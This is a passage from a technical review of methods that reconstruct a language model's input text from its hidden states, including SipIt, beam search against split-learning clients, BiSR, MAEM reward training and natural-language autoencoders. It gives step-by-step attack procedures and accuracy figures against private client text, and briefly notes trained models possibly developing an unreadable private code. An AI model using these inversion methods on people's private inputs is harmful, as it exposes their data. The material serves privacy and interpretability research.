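The capacity of the pseudo-tokens does not limit Rep2Text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) took a frozen Llama-3.1-8B and, for each text, adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce that text. One vector could encode up to 1,568 tokens from a book, with at least 99% of tokens reproduced correctly. A single vector also worked for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, where the model's knowledge of language helps little.

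In the tests on books, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits on average. The decoder lacks about 71 bits for a 16-token Wikipedia passage, which would take up less than 2% of those 4,900 bits, and Rep2Text has 16 such vectors.

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, so the model always had the correct preceding tokens. By contrast, *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment by Mezentsev and Oseledets in which two optimised vectors made a frozen language model output hundreds of tokens in a single pass, with no earlier tokens fed back.

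Both experiments used the text to optimise the vectors, whereas an adapter has to compute its pseudo-tokens in one step from a hidden state that may no longer contain all the details. A frozen decoder could therefore reproduce the passage perfectly given the right input, and any information Rep2Text loses is lost before it reaches the decoder. Either the last token's state doesn't hold the information in a usable form, or the adapter fails to extract it.

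Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, came close to measuring how much a decoder loses by having only one state. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from one of its own hidden states and, separately, from the states of all tokens. A standard copy of Llama-3.1-8B then used only the reconstruction to answer questions, such as which currency is used in a country the text mentions. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

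| Text given to the answering model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction from one state, Llama-3.1-8B inverter | 26% |
| Reconstruction from one state, T5-base inverter | 31% |
| Reconstruction from all states, Llama-3.1-8B inverter | 64% |
| Original text | 64% |

The reconstruction was as useful as the original when the inverter received all the states. With only one state, the same inverter model led to fewer than half as many correct answers, and the much smaller T5-base did slightly better. The number of states mattered far more than the choice between these two inverters. These scores can't be converted to ROUGE-1, because a reconstruction often needs to contain only the right name for the question to be answered correctly. But they suggest that Rep2Text would recover much more than half of a 16-token passage if its adapter received all 16 states.

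Rep2Text's training may not recover everything available in even a single hidden state. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* starts with the same kind of supervised reconstruction, on texts of up to 64 tokens. It then samples eight reconstructions for each hidden state and scores each one by how well another model can answer questions from it and by how many of the original's names and numbers it contains. Finally, it trains the inverter to prefer the better reconstructions to the worse ones. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the source of the hidden states and the decoder, four rounds of this raised the score for questions about the text's general meaning from 0.415 to 0.593, and for questions about details from 0.500 to 0.624. Training only on the better reconstructions helped very little.

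Some of this improvement may be specific to the scoring method, because the model that judged the answers in the final test had also supplied the rewards in training. The average reconstruction grew from 27 words to 49, and the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases rose from under 1% to 28%. A longer, more repetitive text can contain the answers to more questions while being a worse copy of the original, so the same training might not raise ROUGE-1.

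## Checking guesses by recomputing the hidden states

Rep2Text does not test whether the text it generates would produce the hidden state it started from. An attacker with a copy of the target model's layers can do this with a recomputation check, which runs the guessed text through the copy and compares the resulting hidden states with the observed ones. With an exact copy and one observed state per token, a search based on this check has recovered short prompts without error.

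### Why only one text fits

The check can single out the right text because different prompts almost never share a hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves this for the last token's state. If r(s) is that state for a prompt s, the result reads:

if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′), with probability 1

The theorem covers decoder-only models with causal attention, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their components must be smooth functions, such as the GELU activation. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

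The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. A function this smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has no chance of landing in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states. It then shows that a gradient step can change the distribution of possible weights but can't give that set a positive probability.

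Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Computers also round numbers, which the proof doesn't cover, so the paper includes a direct test. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token state in any model. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

In principle, then, even the single vector that Rep2Text receives determines the whole passage. But checking every candidate is impractical, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows roughly 10⁸² passages of 16 tokens, and the paper leaves an efficient method for recovering the passage from a single state to future work.

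### SipIt's position-by-position search

With one state per token, the search becomes short. Because attention is causal, an attacker can settle the first token, then the second, and so on. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, does this. Its example has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b":

1. SipIt runs a, b and c as one-token prompts. Only a reproduces the first observed state, so the first token is a.
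2. It runs "a a", "a b" and "a c". Only "a b" reproduces the second observed state, so the second token is b.

For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V checks instead of the Vᵀ needed to try every prompt. A 16-token prompt to Llama 3 needs at most about 2 million checks.

SipIt usually tests far fewer tokens because it chooses which one to try next instead of going in random order. It adjusts a continuous input vector to move the recomputed state towards the observed one, tests the untried token nearest to that vector, and repeats until a token matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens to GPT-2 Small, a tenth of them random token sequences, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Testing tokens in random order was just as accurate but took over an hour per prompt. On a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt tested about 270 tokens per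 position, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary. It recovered all 50 of the 10-token prompts, taking about nine minutes on each.

So when an attacker has every hidden state and the exact weights, the states contain enough information to recover the text, and any error comes from the inverter. The T5 inverter omitted whole sentences from long prompts even though the states it received determined those sentences. Embedding lookup likewise gets worse with depth because the token becomes harder to read from the state, although the information is still there.

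The theorem guarantees that two states differ, but not by how much, which matters when the states or the weights contain small errors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* also gives an error limit for SipIt, which still finds the right token if the error in the observed state is smaller than half the distance Δ between the two closest candidate states at that position. If Δ is 1.0 and the error is 0.4, the right candidate is 0.4 away from the observed state and every other candidate is at least 0.6 away. Using an approximate copy of the weights has much the same effect as an error in the observed state, because even the right text then gives a slightly different state.

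### A shortlist and a beam

Politis and Pappas tested an attacker in this position. The client fine-tuned GPT-2 on 128 documents and sent out the states after the sixth of its twelve layers. The attacker had only the public weights of those six layers and 32 public documents, and had to recover 32-token Wikipedia passages. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs the public documents through the copied layers and fits a ridge regression that maps each state to its token's embedding.
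2. For each observed state, the attacker applies this map and lists the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings.
3. Working from left to right, the attacker extends the two best partial texts with each of the 32 candidates, recomputes the states and keeps the two texts that match best.

The first position takes 32 checks and each of the other 31 takes 64, for a total of 2,016. Testing all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary at every position would take up to 1.6 million checks, about 800 times as many. The attack recovered 94.20% of tokens and reproduced 13.71% of documents exactly.

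The attack did almost as well with a shorter list, recovering 93.4% of tokens with eight candidates per position and a quarter of the checks. The check seems to matter much more than the length of the list. In a separate experiment without the check, Politis and Pappas took the token nearest to the ridge regression's output and recovered only 63.25%, although other settings also differed.

The shortlist limits the attack, because the check can't choose a token that isn't on it. Giving the attacker the client's fine-tuned layers instead of the public ones raised token accuracy only from 94.2% to 94.8%. In Politis and Pappas's own version of SipIt, limited to 128 steps per token, the same change raised accuracy from 95.2% to 98.1%. SipIt can reach any token in the vocabulary, so it can probably make better use of the client's exact layers.

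Qu and colleagues found the same dependence on a good shortlist in a much larger model, Llama-65B, when they reconstructed its input from the hidden states after 60 of its 80 layers. They first optimised a set of input vectors to reproduce the observed states, with a penalty that kept each vector close to a real token's embedding. Taking the nearest token at each position recovered 54.85% of the tokens in airline reviews. They then listed the ten nearest tokens, added ten that a smaller Llama model predicted from the text recovered so far, and chose among these by recomputing the state, which raised accuracy to 88.38%. Without the penalty, the same procedure reached only 65.09%, presumably because the right token was on the list less often.

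The language model's suggestions help with words such as "of", which are easy to confuse with their neighbours in the embedding table. The decoder uses the recomputed state to accept or reject each suggestion, which limits the risk of fluent but wrong text. It can still accept a fluent wrong token if the right one is missing from the list.

A wrong token doesn't necessarily prevent later tokens from being recovered correctly. One recovered review has a garbled opening, with the flight number "JP650" as "pp250", but the rest is almost word for word. The wrong tokens change every later recomputed state, yet the right candidate can still be the closest match.

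### From token accuracy to exact match

If token errors were independent and equally likely at every position, a token accuracy of 94.2% would mean an exact match of about 14.8% (0.942³²), close to the measured 13.71%. If some positions are harder than others, the calculated exact match is lower, because for any fixed average accuracy, the product is largest when all the accuracies are equal. For example, the chance of getting two tokens right is 0.81 if the accuracy is 0.9 on each, but 0.80 if the accuracies are 1.0 and 0.8.

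In GPT-2's case, the first token is by far the hardest. Politis and Pappas got it wrong in 2,408 of 5,120 reconstructions, an accuracy of about 53%. For the overall figure to be 94.2%, the other 31 positions must average about 95.5%. Treating the first token separately gives:

0.530 × 0.9553³¹ ≈ 0.128

The first token may be hard to recover because the ridge regression was trained on few first tokens. Only 32 of the 1,024 training tokens came first in a document, and their hidden states may differ from the rest because they have no preceding context. In about a third of the mistakes, the attack chose a token that differed from the correct one only by a leading space, which still prevents an exact match.

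The measured 13.71% is slightly above 12.8%, probably because errors cluster in some documents, which raises exact match. In an extreme case, an attack that recovered half of all documents perfectly and 88.4% of the tokens in the rest would still have 94.2% token accuracy, but its exact match would be about 51%.

The table compares the simple calculation with the measured figures for four versions of the attack, all with 32 candidates per position.

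| Version | Token accuracy | Exact match, calculated | Exact match, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public layers | 94.20% | 14.8% | 13.71% |
| Client's fine-tuned layers | 94.81% | 18.2% | 20.23% |
| Public layers, with gradients | 97.38% | 42.8% | 37.77% |
| Public layers, against secret mixup | 86.4% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

The third version also uses the gradients that the server sends back during training. The gradient at each position carries information about the next token, and the attacker uses it to choose half of the candidates. Token accuracy rises by only three points, but exact match nearly triples, because many documents had only one or two errors left to fix. No gradient helps with the first token, which now accounts for more than half of the remaining errors. Treating the first token separately lowers the calculated figure from 42.8% to 36.9%, close to the measured figure.

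The two scores can be far apart, as the last row shows. Secret mixup is a defence that blends each state with one from earlier training data, giving the true state a weight of 75%. It makes names especially hard to recover. Only 48% to 66% of them came out intact across the attacks Politis and Pappas ran against it, and 249 of the 256 documents contain at least one name. Almost every document therefore has a few tokens that are likely to be wrong, so the attacker can read most of the text but almost never recovers a whole document exactly.

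### Two ways to score a beam

Beam search in a whole-sequence decoder usually ranks partial texts by the decoder's own probabilities. The beam in the GPT-2 attack ranks them by how well they reproduce the observed states. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the observed states and g(t₁, …, tᵢ) is the recomputed state at position i, simple versions of the two scores are:

probability score = log p(t₁ | states) + log p(t₂ | states, t₁) + …

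match score = −|g(t₁) − h₁|² − |g(t₁, t₂) − h₂|² − …

A wider beam under the probability score finds text to which the decoder assigns a higher probability, but it can't correct the decoder's bias. For example, the decoder that ranks "couple" above "tuple" because "couple" was more common in its training text still does so when a beam of width two keeps both words. The match score doesn't depend on word frequency. With an exact copy of the layers, only "tuple" of the two reproduces the observed state.

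With an exact copy, a match-scored search needs to keep only one text, provided that the right token is always among the candidates, because that token matches perfectly at every position. A beam is useful when the copy is only approximate. Suppose the true text is "Sent the", and the squared distance at the first position is 0.28 for "Send" and 0.30 for "Sent". A search that keeps one text chooses "Send". The state at the second position also depends on the first word, so adding "the" might increase the total by 0.60 after "Send" but only 0.20 after "Sent". A beam of width two keeps both words and ends with totals of 0.88 and 0.50, so it chooses "Sent the". How much a beam helps in practice is unclear, because Politis and Pappas used only a width of two.

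An attacker could also combine the two scores by having a trained decoder produce several complete texts and keeping the one whose recomputed states match best. This would help only if another candidate were better than the decoder's first choice. Dong and colleagues don't do this with their T5 inverter, which outputs a single text. The match between states can also be used as a reward when training an inverter.

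### Refining a trained inverter's guess

BiSR uses the match to improve a complete text. Its recurrent inverter first guesses a token at every position. The second stage then refines the guess using the attacker's pretrained copy of the client's layers:

1. It replaces the guessed tokens with their embeddings.
2. It adjusts these vectors over 800 optimisation steps, raising the cosine similarity between the states they produce and the observed ones.
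3. It replaces each adjusted vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

This raised the ROUGE-L score on code from 65.08 to 86.93 for LLaMA2, using only the hidden states. Chen and colleagues had trained the recurrent inverter on news articles, which explains its low score on code. The second stage is not trained on any text, so it can move towards tokens that were rare in the inverter's training data and that the inverter would almost never output. The table gives averages over the paper's five main datasets.

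| Target model | Recurrent inverter | After matching the states |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 85.0 | 94.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 81.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT2-large | 86.9 | 96.7 |

The full version of BiSR also uses gradients from the last layers, which raises the score for LLaMA2 on code to 92.62. Neither version of the attack runs the final tokens through the layers to check them. Testing a few neighbours of each adjusted vector, as Qu and colleagues do, might correct some of the remaining errors.

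Gu and colleagues' test on medical questions showed that the optimisation depends on a good starting point. Many sets of input vectors produce similar states without resembling any real text, and a search that starts from scratch can return one of them.

Vec2Text, from 2023, was an earlier design that combined guessing with recomputation. It embeds its current guess and compares the result with the target embedding. Słowikowski and Majewski describe a trained corrector that then refines the guess repeatedly to bring the two embeddings closer. A learned corrector makes sense for a sentence embedding because a single vector doesn't show which word is wrong, whereas with one state per token, the first mismatch shows where the first error is.

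The corrector has to learn what a given mismatch implies about the text, and this doesn't always work for other kinds of input. Correction didn't improve results when Morris and colleagues applied it to next-token probabilities, and didn't consistently improve them when Zhao and colleagues applied it to last-token states. An attacker who instead chooses among candidates by how well they match the hidden states takes less risk, because they can keep the earlier guess whenever a new one fits worse.

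### Gradient-based search without training

A gradient-based search can also start from scratch. The attacker then needs no training pairs but has to run a new optimisation for every text. Dong and colleagues' attacks use 50,000 steps by default.

The simplest version adjusts the input vectors directly. On Llama-2, it reproduced 52.6% of short prompts exactly from the states after layer 2, but only 6.1% after layer 8. The gradients grow as they pass back through more layers, reaching around 10¹² at layer 8, and the optimisation becomes unstable. A second version writes each input vector as a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors derived from the embedding table, and limits the size of the sum. This keeps the gradients manageable. It reproduced 48.2% of prompts exactly after layer 8, 31.7% after layer 16 and 27.4% after layer 24, but only 4.0% after the last layer.

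The states at that depth still determine the prompt, so the drop is a failure of the search. Neither version checks its final tokens by running them through the model. That check would have exposed the mistake in one output, which contained "två017" where the prompt had "2/2/2017".

The timing of the check also matters. Słowikowski and Majewski optimise the vector for each position and test real tokens only at the end, while SipIt tests a real token after every step. On the same 100 prompts of 10 tokens, using the last layer of GPT-2, Słowikowski and Majewski's most accurate setting recovered 96% of the prompts exactly and took 31 seconds per token. SipIt recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token.

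Their attack does show that the check can detect failure without the true text. The total mismatch was around 10⁻¹¹ for prompts recovered exactly and about ten orders of magnitude larger for the others. An attacker with exact weights can therefore tell which reconstructions to trust, and can find the first error by looking for the jump in the mismatch. A trained inverter's output has no such guarantee, even when it is fluent.

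### How close the copy has to be

All these methods need a close copy of the target model's layers, up to the one whose states the attacker observes. This is often realistic in split learning, because clients start from public weights. Dong and colleagues describe how to find a suitable copy when the attacker doesn't know which model produced the states. They train an autoencoder on the states of each well-known model, then pick the model whose autoencoder best reconstructs the observed states as the likely base model. The attacker then uses its public weights.

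The copy doesn't have to be exact. The attack on GPT-2 lost only 0.6 points of token accuracy when it used the public layers, but the client had fine-tuned its model on just 128 short documents. Qu and colleagues attacked Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-65B, without knowing the small LoRA matrices that fine-tuning had added to the earlier layers. They alternated between recovering the text and adjusting their estimate of those matrices. This recovered 85.4% of tokens, compared with 88.4% when they knew all the weights.

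The results for BiSR are less consistent. After the client had trained its layers on code for 24,000 steps, matching the states lowered ROUGE-L on PIQA from 82.63 to 80.15. But on the separately fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, it raised the score from 82.27 to 95.66. Even without the extra training, matching added only 2.4 points in this test, compared with 9.5 in the paper's main results on PIQA. The samples are too small to show when a copy becomes too different to use.

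An attacker without the weights might still run the check by sending each candidate to the target model and reading the states it returns. A 32-token document would need about 2,000 checks, which would be slow and easy to notice. The attacker also couldn't use methods that need gradients through the layers, so a trained classifier would have to supply the shortlist.

Even an exact copy of the model may not help if the client changes the text before computing the states, because the text that best matches those states is then the altered text, not the original. Chen and colleagues tested this with noise-based token substitution. Under weak noise, which changes few tokens, matching the states raised BiSR's score from 85.95 to 91.06. Under the strongest noise, matching them lowered the score from 72.34 to 42.26.

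## Rewarding text that reproduces the hidden state

Recomputed hidden states can also provide the training signal for an inverter. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, called a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM), to turn one vector from the target model into text. The reward is high when the target model, given that text, computes a hidden state that points in nearly the same direction as the vector. The reward doesn't depend on the original words, so a different text that produces the same hidden state scores just as well.

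The method comes from interpretability research. To find out what a vector represents, researchers usually search a large corpus for the passages that produce the states most similar to it. A MAEM generates such passages instead.

### Sampling the inputs that share a state

An earlier method pursued a related aim. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, argued that the information in a vector z lies in the set of inputs that produce nearly the same vector:

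B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here f(x) is the vector the model computes for input x, D is a distance, and ε is a threshold. The threshold is needed because different inputs rarely produce exactly the same vector.

In one experiment, a small transformer counted how often a given letter occurred in a string. At one point in the model, the inputs within the threshold all shared both the letter and its count. At a later point they still shared the count but the letter varied, so the model had dropped most of the information about the letter. A single reconstruction, however accurate, could not have shown this.

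Huang and colleagues trained their decoder with cross-entropy to recover the exact input, so its samples tended to stay close to that input. To reach more of the set, they added noise to the vector and sampled at a higher temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. They then ran every sample through the model and measured its distance from z. The largest model they studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. A MAEM's training reward comes from a similar comparison, and its target model is Qwen3.6-27B.

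### The training loop

The MAEM starts as a full copy of Qwen3.6-27B and learns to read vectors of width 5,120 from the target model's layer 42. Each vector v enters at a placeholder token in the prompt, after the copy's second layer. If r is the copy's own vector at that position, the new one is:

r′ = r + |r| v / |v|

The added part has the same length as r, whatever the length of v. Both models have the same width, so there is no adapter, but the copy still has to learn to interpret a layer-42 vector that it receives early in its own computation.

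It starts learning this in a supervised warm-up on 8 million pairs of vectors and texts. Half the pairs match a hidden state with the 8 to 64 tokens that produced it, which is essentially Rep2Text's task. The other half come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into a large set of recurring features. One feature might respond to the word "perpetuate". Each of these pairs matches a feature's direction with a corpus passage that strongly activates the feature.

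Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

1. The MAEM receives a vector and writes eight texts of up to 192 tokens.
2. The frozen target model reads each text, without receiving the vector, and computes its layer-42 states.
3. The reward for a text is the highest cosine similarity between v and any of the states at its last 16 tokens.
4. The update makes texts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

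If hₜ is the state at token t, the reward before a small length penalty is:

reward = max cos(v, hₜ), over the last 16 tokens

If there were four texts instead of eight, with rewards of 0.85, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.65, the average reward would be 0.75. The update would raise the probability of the first text, lower that of the last and leave the other two about the same. This training doesn't require gradients to pass through the target model or the discrete choice of tokens. The MAEM also trains on its own output, which avoids the mismatch that teacher forcing creates.

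De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran 300 updates with 2,048 vectors each, half hidden states and half feature directions. Some of the hidden states came from contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, far longer than anything the MAEM could write, so it could not always have earned its reward by copying the whole context.

The training has only light safeguards against degenerate text. The length penalty is 0.00025 for each token after the eighth, so a 64-token text loses 0.014 in reward. The training also has no penalty for drifting away from the warmed-up model, though this safeguard is common in this kind of training. The text still stayed readable. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, assigned it a slightly higher probability per token than the source passages. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the source more coherent in about a third of pairs and the MAEM's text more coherent in about a sixth, and the rest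 counted as ties. De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that a MAEM could still learn to produce degenerate text that earns a high reward, and that longer training might bring this out.

### How the reward differs from cross-entropy

Cross-entropy gives credit only for the original text. Suppose the original earns a reward of 1, a close paraphrase 0.95 and nonsense 0.2. The table compares two decoders that each give the original a probability of 10%.

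| Where the other 90% goes | Cross-entropy of the original | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 2.3 | 0.955 |
| Nonsense | 2.3 | 0.28 |

The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the probability of the original. The reward differs between the two decoders, but the first would gain little, at most 0.045, by moving from the paraphrase to the original.

The original text still earns the highest possible reward because it reproduces the state exactly. For a state from a short text, both objectives therefore have the same ideal output but differ in how they score other texts.

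The two measures differ widely in one of the paper's examples. The source is a news passage about breast milk, cut off mid-sentence. Its last 12 words are "We saw that it was highly variable" followed by "milk from different mothers contained". One of the MAEM's texts also ends with 12 words on the subject, "there was lots of variation: guts from different mothers contained different bacteria". The two endings have no matching words at the same position, so their token accuracy is 0%, and their F1 is 42%. But the MAEM's text scores 0.87 on a version of the cosine similarity.

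The reward stays high when the text changes milk to guts, just as it does when the phrasing changes. All four of the MAEM's best texts for this state are about guts. Another method, given only the same state, produced a description that mentions women's milk but scores just 0.58. The state probably contains some information about milk, but getting that word right seems to affect the cosine less than reproducing the way the sentence ends.

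Cosine rewards are also used to train language models to predict text. In an example from *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026), "enjoyed every minute of it" gets 0.961 when the true continuation is "loved every minute of it", whereas an exact-match reward would give it zero. The unrelated continuation "would not recommend it at" still gets 0.463, so a cosine well above zero does not by itself show that two texts are similar.

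### A reward from a trained reconstructor

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), the source of the description that mentions milk, use a different reward. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbalizer writes a description z of a hidden state h, and a reconstructor R predicts the state from the description alone. Both learn to reduce the squared error:

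loss = |h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward.

This loss does not require the description to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this by first training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts behind the hidden states. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. Training on the summaries alone brings the share of variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

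The finished systems showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text, and the rate stayed roughly constant during training. They were right about general themes more often than about details. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

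The descriptions an autoencoder starts with also seem to matter a great deal. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* studies autoencoders that began with implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Reinforcement learning raised their share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In autoencoders that began with plausible descriptions, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

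A MAEM's reward comes from the frozen target model, so it has no reconstructor with which to develop a code. Anyone with the target model's weights can check a text's score by running the text through the model. But the score measures only how similar the states are, and the text about guts scores highly.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* also trains an inverter on its own samples but scores them against the original text, so it can't use a vector that has no source text, such as a feature direction.

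### Results on Qwen3.6-27B

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the MAEM on hidden states from web documents outside its training data. They took 512 states from random positions between tokens 16 and 511, and removed any whose source text shared more than 5% of its seven-token sequences with the training text, a limit they had set before looking at the scores. This left 486 states from 425 documents.

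They scored the texts with a centred cosine, which subtracts the average hidden state from both vectors before comparing them. In a toy example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a raw cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first component. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Centring makes the test stricter and slightly different from the training reward, which used the raw cosine.

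The corpus search split 10 million tokens of web text into overlapping 64-token passages and chose the best match for each state, excluding passages from the state's own document. The NLA was for the same model and layer.

| Method | Average centred cosine |
|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.759 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 0.822 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.850 |
| NLA, one description | 0.567 |
| NLA, best of 2 | 0.612 |
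| Corpus search | 0.572 |
| Untrained copy with the vector, best of 8 | 0.191 |
| Untrained copy without the vector, best of 8 | 0.175 |

A single MAEM text beat the best corpus passage for 92% of the states. Each doubling of the corpus raised the search's score by about 0.025. If that rate held, the search would need a corpus of about 1.7 billion tokens to match one MAEM text on average.

The comparison with the NLA is weaker evidence of which method extracts more information. The lengths are roughly fair, since eight MAEM texts are about as long as two NLA descriptions, but the NLA was never trained to write text that reproduces the state by itself. With its own reconstructor, the NLA explains about 75% of the variance in held-out states. If the reconstructor's predictions are well calibrated, that is a centred cosine of roughly 0.87, about the same as the MAEM's best-of-64 score.

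The MAEM also did much better than two searches that replace tokens in a 32-token string to raise the cosine. On 64 of the states, the searches scored 0.39 and 0.40, while the best of eight MAEM texts scored 0.81. The searches took 82 and 280 times as much computing time per state as writing 64 MAEM texts. Both searches used the raw cosine, which put them at a disadvantage in this comparison. They also had only one state to match, whereas SipIt needs a state for every token to recover the text exactly.

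It isn't clear how much of the MAEM's score comes from its reward. The supervised warm-up also trains it to reconstruct text from a state, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues give no results for a model given the same amount of training on cross-entropy alone. Much of the gap between the MAEM and both corpus search and the NLA could therefore come from the warm-up, which used far more examples than reinforcement learning did.

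Although the MAEM trained on English web text, it beat a search of the relevant corpus in 12 of 21 tests on other languages, programming languages and mathematics. It lost in seven, including Hindi, Thai and the proof language Lean, and two were too close to call. One of its texts for a Czech passage was a good match but was in Polish.

### Reading a vector's meaning

The reward suits questions about what a vector represents, even when no single text produced the vector. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a concept, for 334 known concepts. A language model then read eight texts per vector and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time with the MAEM's texts, 92.8% with NLA descriptions and 61.4% with corpus passages.

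A MAEM can also name something that the original text only implies. One test passage describes a woman who keeps a ration book in a drawer after a telegram arrives and the letters stop. All eight of the MAEM's texts mention war, a word that the passage never uses. Cross-entropy on the original would penalize that word. This example is a hand-picked success. Across 102 such passages, the MAEM named the unstated concept in 28%, compared with 48% for the NLA and 9% for corpus search. The NLA's descriptions were about four times as long, but they still did better when cut to a similar length.

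A text can be a useful reading of a hidden state even when its similarity is low. In another test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to the target model that made it produce a few chosen words after a trigger. They then gave the MAEM the direction that each addition writes into the hidden state. For triggers that were ordinary words, 85% of the MAEM's texts contained at least one of the chosen words, compared with 2% of the passages from corpus search. Yet the best of 16 MAEM texts had an average cosine of 0.066 to the direction, slightly below corpus search's 0.088 and no higher than corpus search reached for random directions. The MAEM had learned to associate such vectors with the right concepts even where its text did not reproduce the vectors.

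The reward does not depend on variety, so a MAEM is less suited to InversionView's aim of showing the whole range of inputs behind a vector. By one measure, eight of its texts for the same feature are equivalent to 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for corpus passages. This lack of variety probably makes the texts a poorer guide to when a feature is active. Descriptions based on them matched 38% of the unseen passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. Choosing more varied texts from 64 samples hardly helped.

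The MAEM also has trouble with features that depend on a token's position rather than the text's topic. With eight attempts, it failed to activate 29% of features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. Another language model, given 16 corpus passages that activate each feature, failed to activate only 3% of the list and table features. So text that activates them exists, but the MAEM couldn't produce it from the direction alone.

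### Recovering the exact words

De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't score the MAEM on token accuracy or exact match, but their examples suggest that it would do poorly on both. In the four held-out cases they excerpt, its best texts keep the general subject and the word at which the state was taken, but most of the other wording differs from the source. One source passage mentions the 2008–2009 financial crisis, but two of the four best texts for it refer to the 2020 downturn instead, with scores of 0.80 and 0.81.

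A score of 0.87 still leaves about a quarter of the centred state's squared length (1 − 0.87²) outside the direction that the text reproduces, and that part may contain the details that distinguish one wording from another. Because of this mismatch, a check that recomputes the state with an exact copy of the target model would reject the passage about guts.

Exact strings of digits are even harder to recover. Some of the additions to the target model responded to a three-digit code, and the MAEM received the direction that detects each code. About a quarter of its 512 texts contained numbers, often in equations or running totals, but none contained the right code.

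## Comparing the inverters on equal terms

A MAEM can reach a cosine of 0.85, the T5 inverter a token F1 of 97 and BiSR a ROUGE-L of 94, but we can't rank the designs by these numbers because almost every study chose its own target model, layer, text and measure. Politis and Pappas built a testing framework, LLM-Attack Suite, to address this problem. They describe an evaluation by eight components: the target, the attacker's position, what the attacker observes, what the attacker knows, the attacker's budget, the text, the measure and the controls. A difference between two scores can be attributed to a design choice only if the other components match or have little effect.

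The table lists the main inverters, their scores, and the settings used to obtain them. All scores are percentages except the MAEM's cosine. "Early layers" are the target model's layers up to the one whose states the attacker observes.

| Inverter | Target model, layer | Hidden states | Test text | Training text | Decoder | Target weights needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embed Parrot | Llama2-7B, 30 of 32 | One per token | Financial questions and answers | Other financial text | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | Embedding table | F1 62.5 |
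| BiSR, GRU alone | LLaMA2-chat-7B, 6 of 32 | One per token | Five kinds, up to 512 tokens | News | GRU, 12M | Public early layers | ROUGE-L 85.0 |
| BiSR, GRU and state matching | LLaMA2-chat-7B, 6 of 32 | One per token | Five kinds, up to 512 tokens | News | GRU, 12M | Public early layers | ROUGE-L 94.1 |
| T5 inverter | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 of 32 | One per token | Chatbot instructions, 26 tokens | Same collection | T5-base, 222M | None | Token F1 96.9, exact match 61.4 |
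| T5 inverter | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 of 32 | One per token | Other instructions, 89 tokens | Different collection | T5-base, 222M | None | Token F1 65.8, exact match 13.0 |
| Rep2Text | Llama-3.1-8B, 10 of 32 | Last token's only | Wikipedia, 16 tokens | Wikipedia | Llama-3.1-8B | None | ROUGE-1 48 |
| SipIt | GPT-2, last layer | One per token | Prompts of 10 tokens | None | None | Exact early layers | Exact match 100 |
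| Ridge map and beam search | GPT-2, 6 of 12 | One per token | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | Wikipedia | Linear map | Public early layers | Token accuracy 94.2, exact match 13.7 |
| Constrained search | Llama-65B, 60 of 80 | One per token | Airline reviews | None | None | Exact early layers | Token accuracy 88.4 |
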